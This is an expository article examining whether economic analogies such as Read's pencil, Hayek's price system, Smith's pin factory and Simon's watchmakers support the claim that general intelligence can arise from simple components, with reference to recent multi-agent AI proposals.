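# Economic Analogies and the Claim That Intelligence Can Be Built from Simple Components

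## The claim, the analogy and what would count as support

In the study of minds and machines, an economic analogy is an argument that a mind could work like an economy, or that engineers could build one that does. Markets coordinate millions of people, each of whom understands only a small part of what they achieve together. Some computer scientists and philosophers have concluded from this that general intelligence could also come from many simple parts joined by suitable rules. The idea draws on economics, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence. Researchers who build systems out of many language models have recently revived it.

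The standard illustration is a pencil. Leonard Read (1958), in *I, Pencil*, an essay written in the pencil's voice, claimed that no one person knows how to make a pencil, although American factories were then producing about one and a half billion a year. Loggers cut cedar in northern California with saws and rope that other people made. A mill in San Leandro cuts the wood into slats and dries, tints and waxes them. Miners dig the graphite in Ceylon, and the factory mixes it with clay from Mississippi and bakes it for hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. Read even includes the lighthouse keepers who guide the ships. He says that nobody in the chain, including the president of the pencil company, contributes more than a "tiny, infinitesimal bit of know-how", and that nobody does the job because they want a pencil. The economist Milton Friedman (1999), in his *Introduction* to a reprint of the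 essay, added that no one in a central office gave these thousands of people orders.

Read drew a political conclusion, that people should be left free to trade. Others extended the idea from pencils to minds. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed in the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986) that one can build a mind from "many little parts, each mindless by itself". The computer scientist Eric Baum added a market, which Minsky's society lacked, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). Baum's "idiots" are small programs, and a price mechanism determines which of them acts next and which new ones may join.

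A component is a part of a larger system, such as a person, a program or a neuron, considered in terms of what it can do alone. A combination mechanism is the set of rules by which components interact, such as prices, auctions, votes, a fixed hierarchy or a training procedure.

### Three claims under one slogan

Someone who says that intelligence can come from simple parts may mean any of three things. The existence claim is that some arrangement of simple components is intelligent. The sufficiency claim, which is much stronger, is that a simple way of combining simple components is enough to produce intelligence. The copying claim is that engineers can find an intelligent arrangement by imitating economies.

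Brains strongly support the existence claim, because billions of neurons wired together can plan a journey or follow a conversation, though no single neuron can. But they neither support nor undermine the sufficiency claim, because nobody has shown that the rules that wire them are simple. Minsky himself wrote that mindless parts yield intelligence when joined "in certain very special ways", and suspected that much of the mind's power comes from the messy cross-connections one would expect from "evolution's countless tricks". Agreeing with him means accepting the existence claim, but it also gives a reason to doubt the sufficiency claim.

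Brains also don't bear on the copying claim, unless a brain is itself a kind of market. In *Competition in the brain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2008) came to believe something close to that. He proposed that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and use chemicals such as dopamine to "buy" influence in their networks. Dennett presented this conjecture as a change of mind and gave no experimental support for it. Even if it is right, competition between cells would be only one of the many ingredients that evolution put in the brain, and we still wouldn't know what competition could do alone.

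The sufficiency claim implies the existence claim, but not vice versa. The copying claim could be true even if the sufficiency claim is false, because real economies depend on contract law, courts, accounting and habit as well as prices, and a system that copied all of these would not be simple.

Writers still move from the claim that wholes can have abilities their parts lack to the claim that a short set of rules will produce a mind. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026), which proposes a program for moving from explanation to engineering, cites perception in populations of neurons, foraging in ant colonies and the unprogrammed abilities of large artificial networks as evidence that intelligence is emergent. Its list also includes self-organised criticality and the chemical origins of order, which are not cases of intelligence. The list is good support for the first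 claim but gives an engineer no particular reason to expect the second to be true.

### What "simple" can mean

A component can be simple because it is small (one among very many), narrow (doing one kind of job), ignorant of the whole (acting only on local information), or unintelligent. A neuron is simple in all these ways. Read's graphite miner is small relative to the economy and has perhaps never seen a pencil, but the miner is intelligent, and is narrow only in a qualified way.

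The qualification matters because only the job is narrow. Read says that the miner and the logger differ only in their type of know-how, and nothing in the essay suggests that the miner could not have learned logging. Read also explains the whole pattern of cooperation by saying that each participant "sees" that he can exchange his tiny know-how for the goods he needs. To see that, a person has to compare offers, judge what an hour of work is worth and change trades when another one pays better, which are among the most general human abilities.

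Minsky cared most about the last sense of the word. In *The World of Blocks*, a section of the same book, he describes an imaginary agent called Builder that stacks a child's blocks by calling on lesser agents such as Find and Get. Minsky warns that anyone who explains intelligence this way must check at every step that none of the agents is itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory resembles the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. Whenever an agent has to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of agents that do simpler things. Dennett had defended the same strategy in 1978. He proposed replacing the little man in the head with a committee of less clever ones, and repeating this until each member need only pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. He later described neurons as mindless, like yeast cells, but also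 highly competent at staying alive, so an unintelligent component need not be crude.

A simple component can therefore be defined more strictly as one that lacks the ability the whole is meant to have, and could not gain it from more time or resources alone. Whether a component is simple depends on the ability in question. A person is not a simple component with respect to general intelligence, but comes fairly close to being one with respect to making pencils by the billion. Even then, a person with several lifetimes and enough tools might learn every trade involved.

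Narrowness is the easiest kind of simplicity to overcome by combination, and a small model shows how. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, imagine a coder with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the reverse. They define a team's competence *L* as the harmonic mean of its average skills in the two tasks, which penalises whichever is weaker:

*L* = 2 / (1/ȳ₁ + 1/ȳ₂)

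Here ȳ₁ is the team's average coding skill and ȳ₂ its average writing skill. Alone, the coder and the writer each score 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each task and scores 5, which is higher than any member scores alone. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. But if every member has a skill of 1 at both tasks, the team's competence is 1 whatever its size, even if a larger team gets more done per head by dividing the work. In this model, members can make up for each other's weaknesses, but the team cannot gain a skill that no member has. This limit is assumed in the averaging, so it does not prove anything about minds, but it helps distinguish between pooling existing abilities and producing new ones, either of which a defender of the slogan might mean.

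Recent proposals assume components of different ability. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of artificial agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the trend analysis, and an orchestrator assembles a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. They support the hypothesis partly by comparison with corporations and financial markets. The agents they describe are limited but not mindless. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) starts with agents that are already generally intelligent and examines whether fully automated firms and agent economies could carry them beyond the human level. The comparison with human economies is closer in this case because people are generally intelligent too, but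 for the same reason it has no bearing on what simple components can do.

### Emergence, general intelligence and credit assignment

In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines emergence as the appearance in a whole system of a property that its parts do not have. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, though a single gold atom is not. Mass is not emergent, because the mass of the whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. McKenzie concedes that there is no agreed definition, but this one is clear enough to apply to the pencil. An economy's capacity to make pencils in great numbers is emergent, but general intelligence is not, because the people in the economy already have it, and this is awkward for the analogy. McKenzie also stresses that someone who knows the parts of a system and the rules of their interaction often cannot predict what the whole will do. An engineer who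 tries to copy an economy by putting small programs into a market will therefore usually have to run the market to find out what happens.

General intelligence is the ability to solve new problems across many different domains, beyond those a system was built for. How hard the three claims are to satisfy depends a good deal on how that definition is made precise. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured over ten cognitive domains. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised modules, each excellent in its own domain, would count as general intelligence, because most human expertise is itself narrow and brittle. If that is right, collecting enough specialists would be sufficient, and a large economy looks like a good model for doing so. François Chollet, as quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization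 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. A fixed set of specialists could score poorly on that measure however many tasks it covered. To score well, a combination mechanism would have to create or retrain components as new problems arrived. The same paper rejects generality as a standard, since it holds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring speed of adaptation instead.

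Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier steps or parts deserve reward for a final result. If a program makes forty moves and then succeeds, some of the moves helped, some did nothing and some did harm, and a learning system has to tell them apart to improve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) distinguishes between passing credit back from the outcome to earlier steps and dividing it among agents. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), credit assignment gets harder as the chain of actions becomes more complex. In an economy, payments both pass credit back and divide it. The buyer pays the shop, the shop pays the factory, the factory pays the mill and the mill pays the logger, so money moves back along the chain without anyone having to track the whole of it. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in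 *Economy of Minds*, follow Baum in building payments of this kind into a population of language-model agents. This looks like the most useful thing economies and learning programs might have in common, because it is a definite procedure that a programmer can write down.

### Testing an argument from analogy

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy. A source *S* is similar to a target *T* in certain known respects, and *S* has some further feature *Q*, so *T* also has *Q* or something like it. Here *S* is an economy and *T* is a collection of simple programs. Both have many parts that act on local information and exchange payments, with no director issuing orders. The further feature *Q* is that the whole does what no part can do.

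Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so, because those logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock. Mary Hesse, whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern discussion, therefore required that the shared features be causally connected to the further feature being inferred, and that the target not be known to lack any essential feature of the source. She thought the old comparison of heat with a flowing fluid failed the second condition once physicists found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

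Hesse's conditions may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that lightning too would be attracted by metal points. It was a good guess, though Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points. Paul Bartha's version of the conditions, published in 2010, allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further one, some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it. Franklin concluded only, "Let the experiment be made." An analogy can justify testing an idea without making the idea probable, and that is enough to justify much of the interest in economic models of mind.

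Applying Bartha's test to an economy means identifying what gets the pencils made. If it is almost entirely prices and payments, the connection might still hold when programs replace people. If production depends on what the traders notice, remember and work out for themselves, the difference between a person and a small program is critical. Imas and colleagues lean toward the second view in one respect, since their model treats coordination as a capability that agents have in different degrees, alongside their skill at particular tasks. The factor-isolation objection is that the parts of an economy are people, who are intelligent before any market organises them, so we cannot tell from an economy's success what the same organisation would do for simple parts.

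Whether the claim is true and whether economies are evidence for it are separate questions. Brains are enough to support the existence claim without any evidence from economies. To support the sufficiency claim, a system must have rules short enough to write down and components whose individual abilities have been measured, and it must handle new problems in many domains. The most informative tests either weaken the components or change the rules, while keeping the other fixed. The copying claim also requires comparing a system that uses prices and payments with one that has the same components but doesn't use them.

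## What real economies are said to show

There are two arguments from real economies for the idea that simple parts can do clever things together. The first is that prices let people who know almost nothing about the wider economy respond sensibly to changes in it. The second is that the division of labour lets a group do what none of its members can, even when each job takes hardly any skill. The two arguments rest on different evidence and face different objections.

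### A shortage of tin

The argument from prices comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay against central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek's premise is that nobody has all the knowledge an economy needs. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a trader knows that some commodity is cheaper in the next town. No planning office could collect such facts in time, and statistics would leave out the details that matter, so decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot". But he can't see the rest of the economy, so he needs some way of fitting his decisions to it.

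Hayek uses tin to show how prices coordinate people. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for it, a few people learn of the change directly and redirect their supplies, and the price rises. Users elsewhere respond by using less tin. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer, so people look for substitutes for them too. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, even though hardly any of them know why and nobody has ordered them to. Hayek calls this a marvel because people move in the right direction, but he thinks the adjustments are probably never perfect.

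The price of tin shows only how hard tin has become to get compared with other things. It doesn't show the cause, and Hayek thinks it very significant that users don't need to know it. It also doesn't show how long the shortage will last or what could replace tin in a particular product. A food canner who sees the price rise has to know about glass and coated steel, judge what customers will accept, and guess whether new machinery would pay for itself before tin gets cheap again. Hayek compares a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. The comparison is good, but it creates a difficulty for the claim that the parts can be simple, because the engineer has to understand the engine to use the dials.

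Some of the work in an economy takes very little thought. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, explains in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) that bringing supply and demand roughly into balance requires little more than that prices fall when there is a surplus, and that producers cut output when prices fall or stocks pile up. A buyer could take part by following the rule "buy less when it costs more". Simon admired Hayek's argument because it started from the limits of human calculation and didn't need the claim that markets find the best possible outcome.

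But matching the supply of tin to demand is different from finding another way to package food. Hayek's account includes both. He says that "constant deliberate adjustments" keep goods flowing, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver, and he rejects the idea that the economy is stable because random changes cancel out. In *Hayek and the Machines*, James Caton (2025) also reads Hayek's argument as one that "leans on economizing agents with heterogeneous knowledge", who can learn. Caton counts Baum among the computer modellers whom Hayek inspired.

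In a less famous passage of the essay, Hayek argues that even a single mind with all the facts would not rework its whole plan whenever some small thing changed. It would give each scarce resource a number reflecting how much that resource mattered to the whole plan, and use these numbers to make adjustments. He then compares the market to this mind, saying that prices coordinate different people in the same way that these private values coordinate the parts of one person's plan. If Hayek is right, a mind could make good use of something like prices without containing any traders. That is a reason to borrow prices as a technique of calculation, but it has no bearing on how clever the parts of a mind must be.

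### Weighing and thinking

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares people's offers and arrives at a price, but somebody has to come up with the offers. A company can hire its cleaners through the market, but the cleaning contractor still has to decide who cleans what and when, presumably without holding an auction among the cleaners. In the tin example, the canner thought of using glass, and the market compared the canner's bid with everyone else's.

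This argument works against the view that the intelligence is in the prices, but it doesn't show that every proposal must come from a thinker. Natural selection, like a market, filters proposals without thinking, and random mutation supplied enough of them to produce brains. Branwen makes the same comparison, treating markets and evolution as slow outer processes that correct faster, more fallible ones, such as a manager's plans or an animal's learning. However, the outer process gives little information about what went wrong. A company may make millions of decisions and learn only that it has gone bankrupt. Payments between firms don't solve the credit assignment problem inside each firm, which is to work out which decisions contributed to the result.

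In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, applies the word "intelligence" to systems that take in information, process it in ways that are hard to see into, and produce decisions or more valuable information. He includes both markets and bureaucracies. Yet his account of how markets work is close to Branwen's. Markets reduce the world to prices, treat wheat and Rembrandts alike, and set those prices without understanding what drives them. He describes them as "mindless and purposeless". Danzig said much the same about machine learning, and thought that only people could understand causes. Those claims are out of date, but his description of markets doesn't depend on them.

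So Branwen and Danzig disagree mostly about what a word means. A market combines many bids into one price, which no bidder could do alone, but any general intelligence in the market still belongs to the traders.

### Most of a market economy is inside firms

Simon also doubted that "market economy" was the right name for what Hayek and others were describing, and argued in *Organizations and Markets* (1991) that modern industrial economies are better called organisational economies. He imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as solid green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would report large green areas joined by red lines, because most of the inhabitants are employees of firms. Simon later estimated that roughly 80% of economic activity in the United States takes place inside organisations, which make almost no use of markets internally.

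Simon acknowledged that the picture fits rich countries best. *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020), a post on the Conversable Economist blog that reprints the passage, adds International Labour Organization figures showing that about 60% of the world's workers, and about 90% of those in low-income countries, have informal jobs.

In *A Galbraithian Perspective on Epistemic Institutionalism and True Liberalism*, Theodore Burczak (2020) points out that even someone who shapes tin today probably works for a large company, where purchasing managers decide where the sheet metal goes and the company administers the prices. Burczak draws on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who thought that large firms combine scattered knowledge mainly through committees. One engineer knows how paint sticks and another knows how metals differ in weight and durability, and to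 design a car they have to talk to find out whether their ideas fit together. If they tried to sell each other advice instead, either could hold out for better terms once the work was under way, because specialists of this kind are hard to replace at short notice.

For the economic analogy, the role of conversation matters more than the 80% figure. A component needs far more intelligence to explain an idea to a colleague, understand the objection and come back with something better than it needs to respond to a price. If economies owe much of their success to talk among experts, a programmer who copies only the prices has left out a large part of the combination mechanism, the part that most needs intelligent components.

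Hayek partly answered this by noting that even a large mechanised plant relies on the market for roof tiles, stationery and a thousand other things it can't make for itself. Most people may work inside firms, but no firm plans the whole economy. Simon accepted this, and in his later book preferred the clumsy name "organization-&-market economy". He thought eastern Europe had shown the need for both, since its economies collapsed because they lacked working markets and then performed poorly because they lacked effective organisations. Real economies use prices and orders together, so anyone who treats an economy's success as evidence for a mechanism for combining simple components has to say which mechanism they mean.

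### The pin factory

The argument from the division of labour is older. In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) describes how pin-making is divided into about eighteen operations, with one man drawing out the wire, another straightening it, a third cutting it and a fourth sharpening the point. He saw a small workshop where ten men shared these operations, some doing two or three each. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could certainly not make twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. On these figures, the gain per man is at least 240-fold and may be as much as 4,800-fold.

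The argument about minds starts from the pin workshop, where each operation is simple and the man who does it need not understand the rest. Together the men make pins at a rate that none of them could approach alone. So a whole can have an ability that its parts lack, and the parts need no general ability to give it that. If this is true of making pins, perhaps it is true of thought. Later in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith warns that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations generally becomes "as stupid and ignorant" as a human being can be. This gives the argument some unintended support, because such men could presumably still make pins.

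Smith's figures don't quite support this conclusion, because they compare practised men in a team with an untrained man on his own. He gives three causes for the gain: greater dexterity, less time lost in moving between tasks, and the invention of machines. His figures for nail-making help to separate the effect of dexterity from the other two, because one person makes the whole nail, working the bellows, heating the iron and forging every part. A blacksmith who has never made nails produces 200 or 300 bad ones a day, while boys who have done nothing else each produce more than 2,300. Practice alone therefore seems to raise output about eight to twelve times. Nail-making and pin-making are different trades, so we can't simply divide one figure by the other, but some of the 240-fold gain in pin-making must come from training each man rather than from the way the men work together.

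The machines are a bigger problem for the inference. According to Smith, ordinary workmen invented many of them. On the first steam engines, a boy had to open and shut a valve each time the piston rose or fell. One boy, who wanted to play with his friends, noticed that a string tied from the valve's handle to another part of the machine would do the job for him. His job was very simple, and he improved the engine with abilities the job didn't require. A workshop can run from day to day with very little thought from its workers, but improving it takes someone who can think beyond his own task. General intelligence, as the ability to solve new problems, is much more like improving a workshop than running one.

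The pin factory is also a firm. Someone divided the work into eighteen operations, hired the men and bought the wire, and someone would have to rearrange the work if customers wanted needles instead. Smith then gives an example without a director, a labourer's woollen coat, which takes the work of shepherds, dyers, weavers, merchants, shipbuilders and sailors. Read's pencil is a later example of the same kind. But many of the people involved in making the coat do work that is far from simple, such as finding buyers or designing ships, so neither of Smith's examples has both simple parts and no designer.

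### Specialised machines

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital contracts, used specialisation to argue against the idea of a general intelligence. He was criticising predictions, popular around 2010, of a "singularity" in which machines would rapidly improve themselves beyond human understanding. He argued that the modern economy runs on extreme specialisation and that computing has developed in the same way, with machines taking over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting, each as a separate skill. He expected artificial intelligence to go on producing machines that were very good at one task and very bad at everything else. He doubted that even the human mind was general, and he thought specialised machines would easily beat any general machine in the marketplace if someone did build one.

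Szabo looked at the parts of an economy and found no general intelligence there. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, was more interested in what specialised parts could do together. In a 2019 report he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. Some services would do AI research, so the collection could keep adding to its own abilities without any single agent rewriting itself. The fact that economies are full of specialists therefore supports both the forecast that general AI will never matter much and the forecast that many narrow services will together produce something equivalent to it.

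Some of Drexler's readers have explained his picture through economics. Companies buy services from each other because that is often cheaper than learning to do everything themselves, which is one reason no monopoly supplies the world. These readers also point out an exception, called economies of scope. A petrol station has already paid for its site and staff, so it can sell snacks at little extra cost. By the same logic, a single general system will beat a collection of specialists wherever learning one task makes the next one easier to learn. The analogy can't show how often that happens in AI, and the frequency could change as systems become more capable.

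So far, general systems have done better than Szabo expected. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, observes that the leading general-purpose models are the best available at nearly every task AI can do, with a few exceptions such as Go. When a specialised product does better, the next general model usually overtakes it within months. Drexler's picture fits this evidence better than Szabo's, because one general model can provide many different services if people give it different instructions and tools. But then the components behind the services are not simple, so the picture is no longer an example of general ability from narrow parts.

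### Trade as a remedy for human limits

The essay's main argument is that economists mistakenly treat a remedy for human weaknesses as a truth about intelligence. People trade because they can't merge. Learning takes years, nobody can copy a skill into another person's head, and a person busy practising law can't practise medicine at the same time. We need prices because wants and costs are scattered and hidden, and contracts because we can't look into each other's minds to check a promise. An AI that had mastered contract law could pass on the relevant weights (the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned), so it would no more need an internal market than the two halves of a brain do.

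Several commenters on the essay thought this made copying sound too easy. If AI systems kept learning on the job, two copies of the same system might diverge until neither could use what the other had learned. They could exchange written notes instead, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. One commenter compared skills to software libraries, which are easy to copy but hard to integrate safely. Others argued that an AI becomes a specialist as soon as someone gives it the documents for a particular job, some of which may be confidential. The essay's author replied that there can't be much job-specific knowledge to learn, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years.

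That reply works better for skills than for current information. A perfect copy of last year's best shipping agent wouldn't know that Hayek's steamer is half-empty this week. Someone or something on the spot has to notice and pass it on. As for the two halves of the brain, Dennett conjectured that something like trade goes on between its parts, and one commenter would be astonished if it didn't, but offers little evidence.

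Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn the question of whether knowledge can move into a mathematical model. Imagine a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into learning the neighbourhood's tastes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Managers try harder if they own their cafés, because they could then keep some of the benefit after falling out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, on the other hand, it can run them as one business. Let *λ*, which is at least 1, be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let *α*, between 0 and 1, be the share of that value, before any such multiplication, that a manager could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

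*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

For example, if managers could achieve a fifth of the value alone, joint direction would have to make their effort more than 60% more valuable.

This assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If it can't, a café is worthless to headquarters without its manager, joint direction adds nothing when a manager is missing, and local ownership always produces more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's conclusion. They then argue that AI undermines its premise, because sales data, transcripts and sensor records let headquarters store and copy much of what a manager knows.

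Headquarters also has limited attention. With *N* identical managers, and a headquarters that can only handle the information from *K* of the cafés, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and *α* again a fifth, *λ* has to exceed about 1.24 if headquarters can handle all ten, about 2.5 if it can handle five, and about 6.2 if it can handle only two. Better computers raise *K*, which favours central control. This was happening long before language models. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system run from headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, what it should bake and when it should hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, such as those involving rare situations, split-second timing or a legal duty to use human judgement, but they think these will make up a shrinking share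 of the economy.

Nobody has measured *λ* or *α* for an economy, and the model is about motivating people, while programs may not need motivating. It still shows that Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot depends on knowledge staying where it arises. That is unavoidable in an economy, but it is largely a design choice in a computer, because an engineer can give all the programs in a system the same memory. The engineer would need some other reason to make them trade, such as limits on how much any one program can process.

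Strauss (2026), in *Where Does Intelligence Reside?*, argues that AI makes markets more necessary. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while the information in a market changes with every purchase. Strauss therefore argues that AI depends on markets for fresh information, and that it should develop through many specialised producers connected by open standards. Strauss draws on the economist Allyn Young, who wrote in 1928 that specialisation leads to more specialisation, because each firm that specialises lets other firms buy something they would otherwise have to make. Early car companies grew this way; Ford, for example, bought its engines from the Dodge brothers.

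Strauss is right that a model with fixed weights needs new information from outside, but that information doesn't have to come as prices. It can also come from conversations with users and the documents they upload, as Strauss mentions. The weights are fixed because companies currently build these systems that way. A model that kept learning would not be the "stale set of encyclopedias" that Strauss fears, though it would still need information about the world.

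Strauss's best evidence is about people. In 1967 the Bolshevichka factory in Moscow made men's suits in the numbers and styles that a central committee had guessed people would need. Soviet industry was good at making heavy machinery but bad at making consumer goods, with much waste and outdated methods. The company still makes menswear, but now responds to what customers buy. This is about as close as economic history comes to changing the rules while keeping the components the same, because there is no reason to think the tailors became more intelligent when central planning ended. Ownership, technology and foreign trade also changed, so prices can't explain the whole difference, but the contrast is still evidence that prices help people match what they make to what others want. Together with Hayek's tin and Smith's coat, it gives good reason to believe that people can coordinate on a very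 large scale without a central plan, even when each knows very little about what the others are doing.

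## What modular systems are said to show

A modular system consists of units that work largely on their own and are often made of smaller units. Watches, animals and large computer programs have this structure. Their parts aren't people, so they avoid the main problem with using economies as evidence about simple parts. But we still have to explain how the parts came to fit together.

### Two watchmakers

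*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) argues for the importance of modules with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phoning in orders. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first makes units of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch. He loses only the unit he is working on when the phone rings, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

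Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without being interrupted, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million, so he will start about 23,000 watches for each one he finishes. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only ten steps, which he gets through without an interruption about 90% of the time.

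Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. He multiplied the ratio of their chances of success (about 20,000) by the ratio of the work each man loses in an interruption (100 parts against 5), and divided by Hora's 111 units. This is a little hard on Tempus, because most of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps rather than five. The exact average number of steps needed to complete an unbroken run of *n* is

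*E*(*n*) = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

where *p* is the chance of an interruption at each step. On this formula Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps and Hora about 1,170, so Hora is about 2,000 times faster. At a minute a step, Hora finishes a watch in under 20 hours, while Tempus has to work day and night for more than four years.

Hora's whole advantage comes from the interruptions. Without them, as *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) points out, Tempus would be slightly faster. He would need 1,000 minutes and Hora would need 1,110, because Hora also has to join his units together. If the chance of an interruption were one in a thousand, Hora would be only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus according to the formula, and at one in five thousand they would be about equally fast.

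Simon didn't take the number seriously as an estimate of anything in nature, but he concluded that complex things can evolve from simple ones much faster if there are stable forms in between. Nobody has to plan this, since parts can come together at random and the stable combinations will last long enough to become parts of something larger. Simon thought this was why so many complex things in nature are made of parts within parts.

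The calculation assumes that the watch can be divided into stable units and that Hora has found them. Hapgood's *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016), an essay on teaching materials, points out that with the wrong sub-assemblies Hora does little better than Tempus. Anyone trying to build a mind piece by piece is in Tempus's position if most of the abilities that make up intelligence are useless until the others are in place, and the parable gives no evidence on whether they are.

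Simon's other example makes the same assumption easier to see. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. The click solves the credit assignment problem, because the burglar can tell that one dial is right before the others are. Simon argued that people solve hard problems by noticing similar signs of progress. An engineer who divides a mind into modules also needs some sign that each module is right, and dividing the problem doesn't provide one.

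### Nearly separate parts

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly inside modules and only weakly between them. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. At first the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours it is nearly even within each room, though some rooms are still much warmer than others. After a few days it is nearly even throughout the building.

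Let *rᵢⱼ* be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* for each degree of difference between them. The building is nearly decomposable because we can group the cubicles by room so that every large *rᵢⱼ* lies within a group and every other one is below some small number *ε*. Over a short period, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, each room responds to the others only through their overall temperatures, so we need only one thermometer per room.

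By this definition an economy is roughly modular too. Simon observed that the price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices and quantities of a few other commodities and on a few economy-wide measures, such as the average price level. He made an exception for consumers, whose spending is strongly linked to most industries.

It is much less clear whether minds are nearly decomposable. Simon admitted that hierarchies may seem common partly because we fail to notice or understand other kinds of complex systems. Introducing a reprint of the paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers called Simon's assumption "a little optimistic" because connections that cut across the modules are nonlinear, so a weak one may still have large effects that nobody can predict in general. In later debates about artificial general intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky described intelligence as a set of interdependent subsystems,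 and Richard Loosemore, drawing on research into complex systems, doubted that engineers could work out a mind's behaviour from its local rules.

Near-decomposability also doesn't require simple parts. One of Simon's own examples is a company, where people talk more within departments than between them. A university is nearly decomposable in the same sense, and its departments are made up of intelligent people. Simon's argument helps explain how a complicated system could come into existence, but it is compatible with any amount of intelligence in the parts.

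### A child builds a tower

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* requires the parts to be simple. His example in *The World of Blocks* is a child stacking blocks. The agent called Builder has three helpers. The first chooses a place for the tower, the second, called Add, puts another block on it, and the third decides whether the tower is high enough. Add calls on Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to locate a block. Get uses Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to take hold of it. Put uses Move to carry the block to the top of the tower and Release to let it go. Minsky's tree continues below these agents, but he doesn't name the lower ones.

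Builder is simple, just a few switches that turn other agents on and off. Most of the difficulty is in the agents below it. See has to recognise blocks of any size and colour, in any light, even when something partly hides them. Move has to steer the arm along a complicated path without hitting the tower or the child's face. Find has to work out which blocks are free to use, and Minsky concedes that it would have to "understand" the scene in terms of its goal. Recognising objects in a cluttered room is harder than deciding to add one more block, so the parts at this level are narrower but not simpler.

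Minsky knew this from experience. *Easy Things Are Hard*, another section of the book, describes a robot that he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to build at MIT in the late 1960s, with a mechanical hand and a television camera for an eye. They and their students spent several years writing Move, See, Grasp and hundreds of other small programs. When the vision programs worked badly, they added programs that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that things were where they seemed to be, and others that confirmed after each step that the hand had done what the plan required. The project left them wondering whether even a thousand such skills would be enough for a child to fill a pail with sand.

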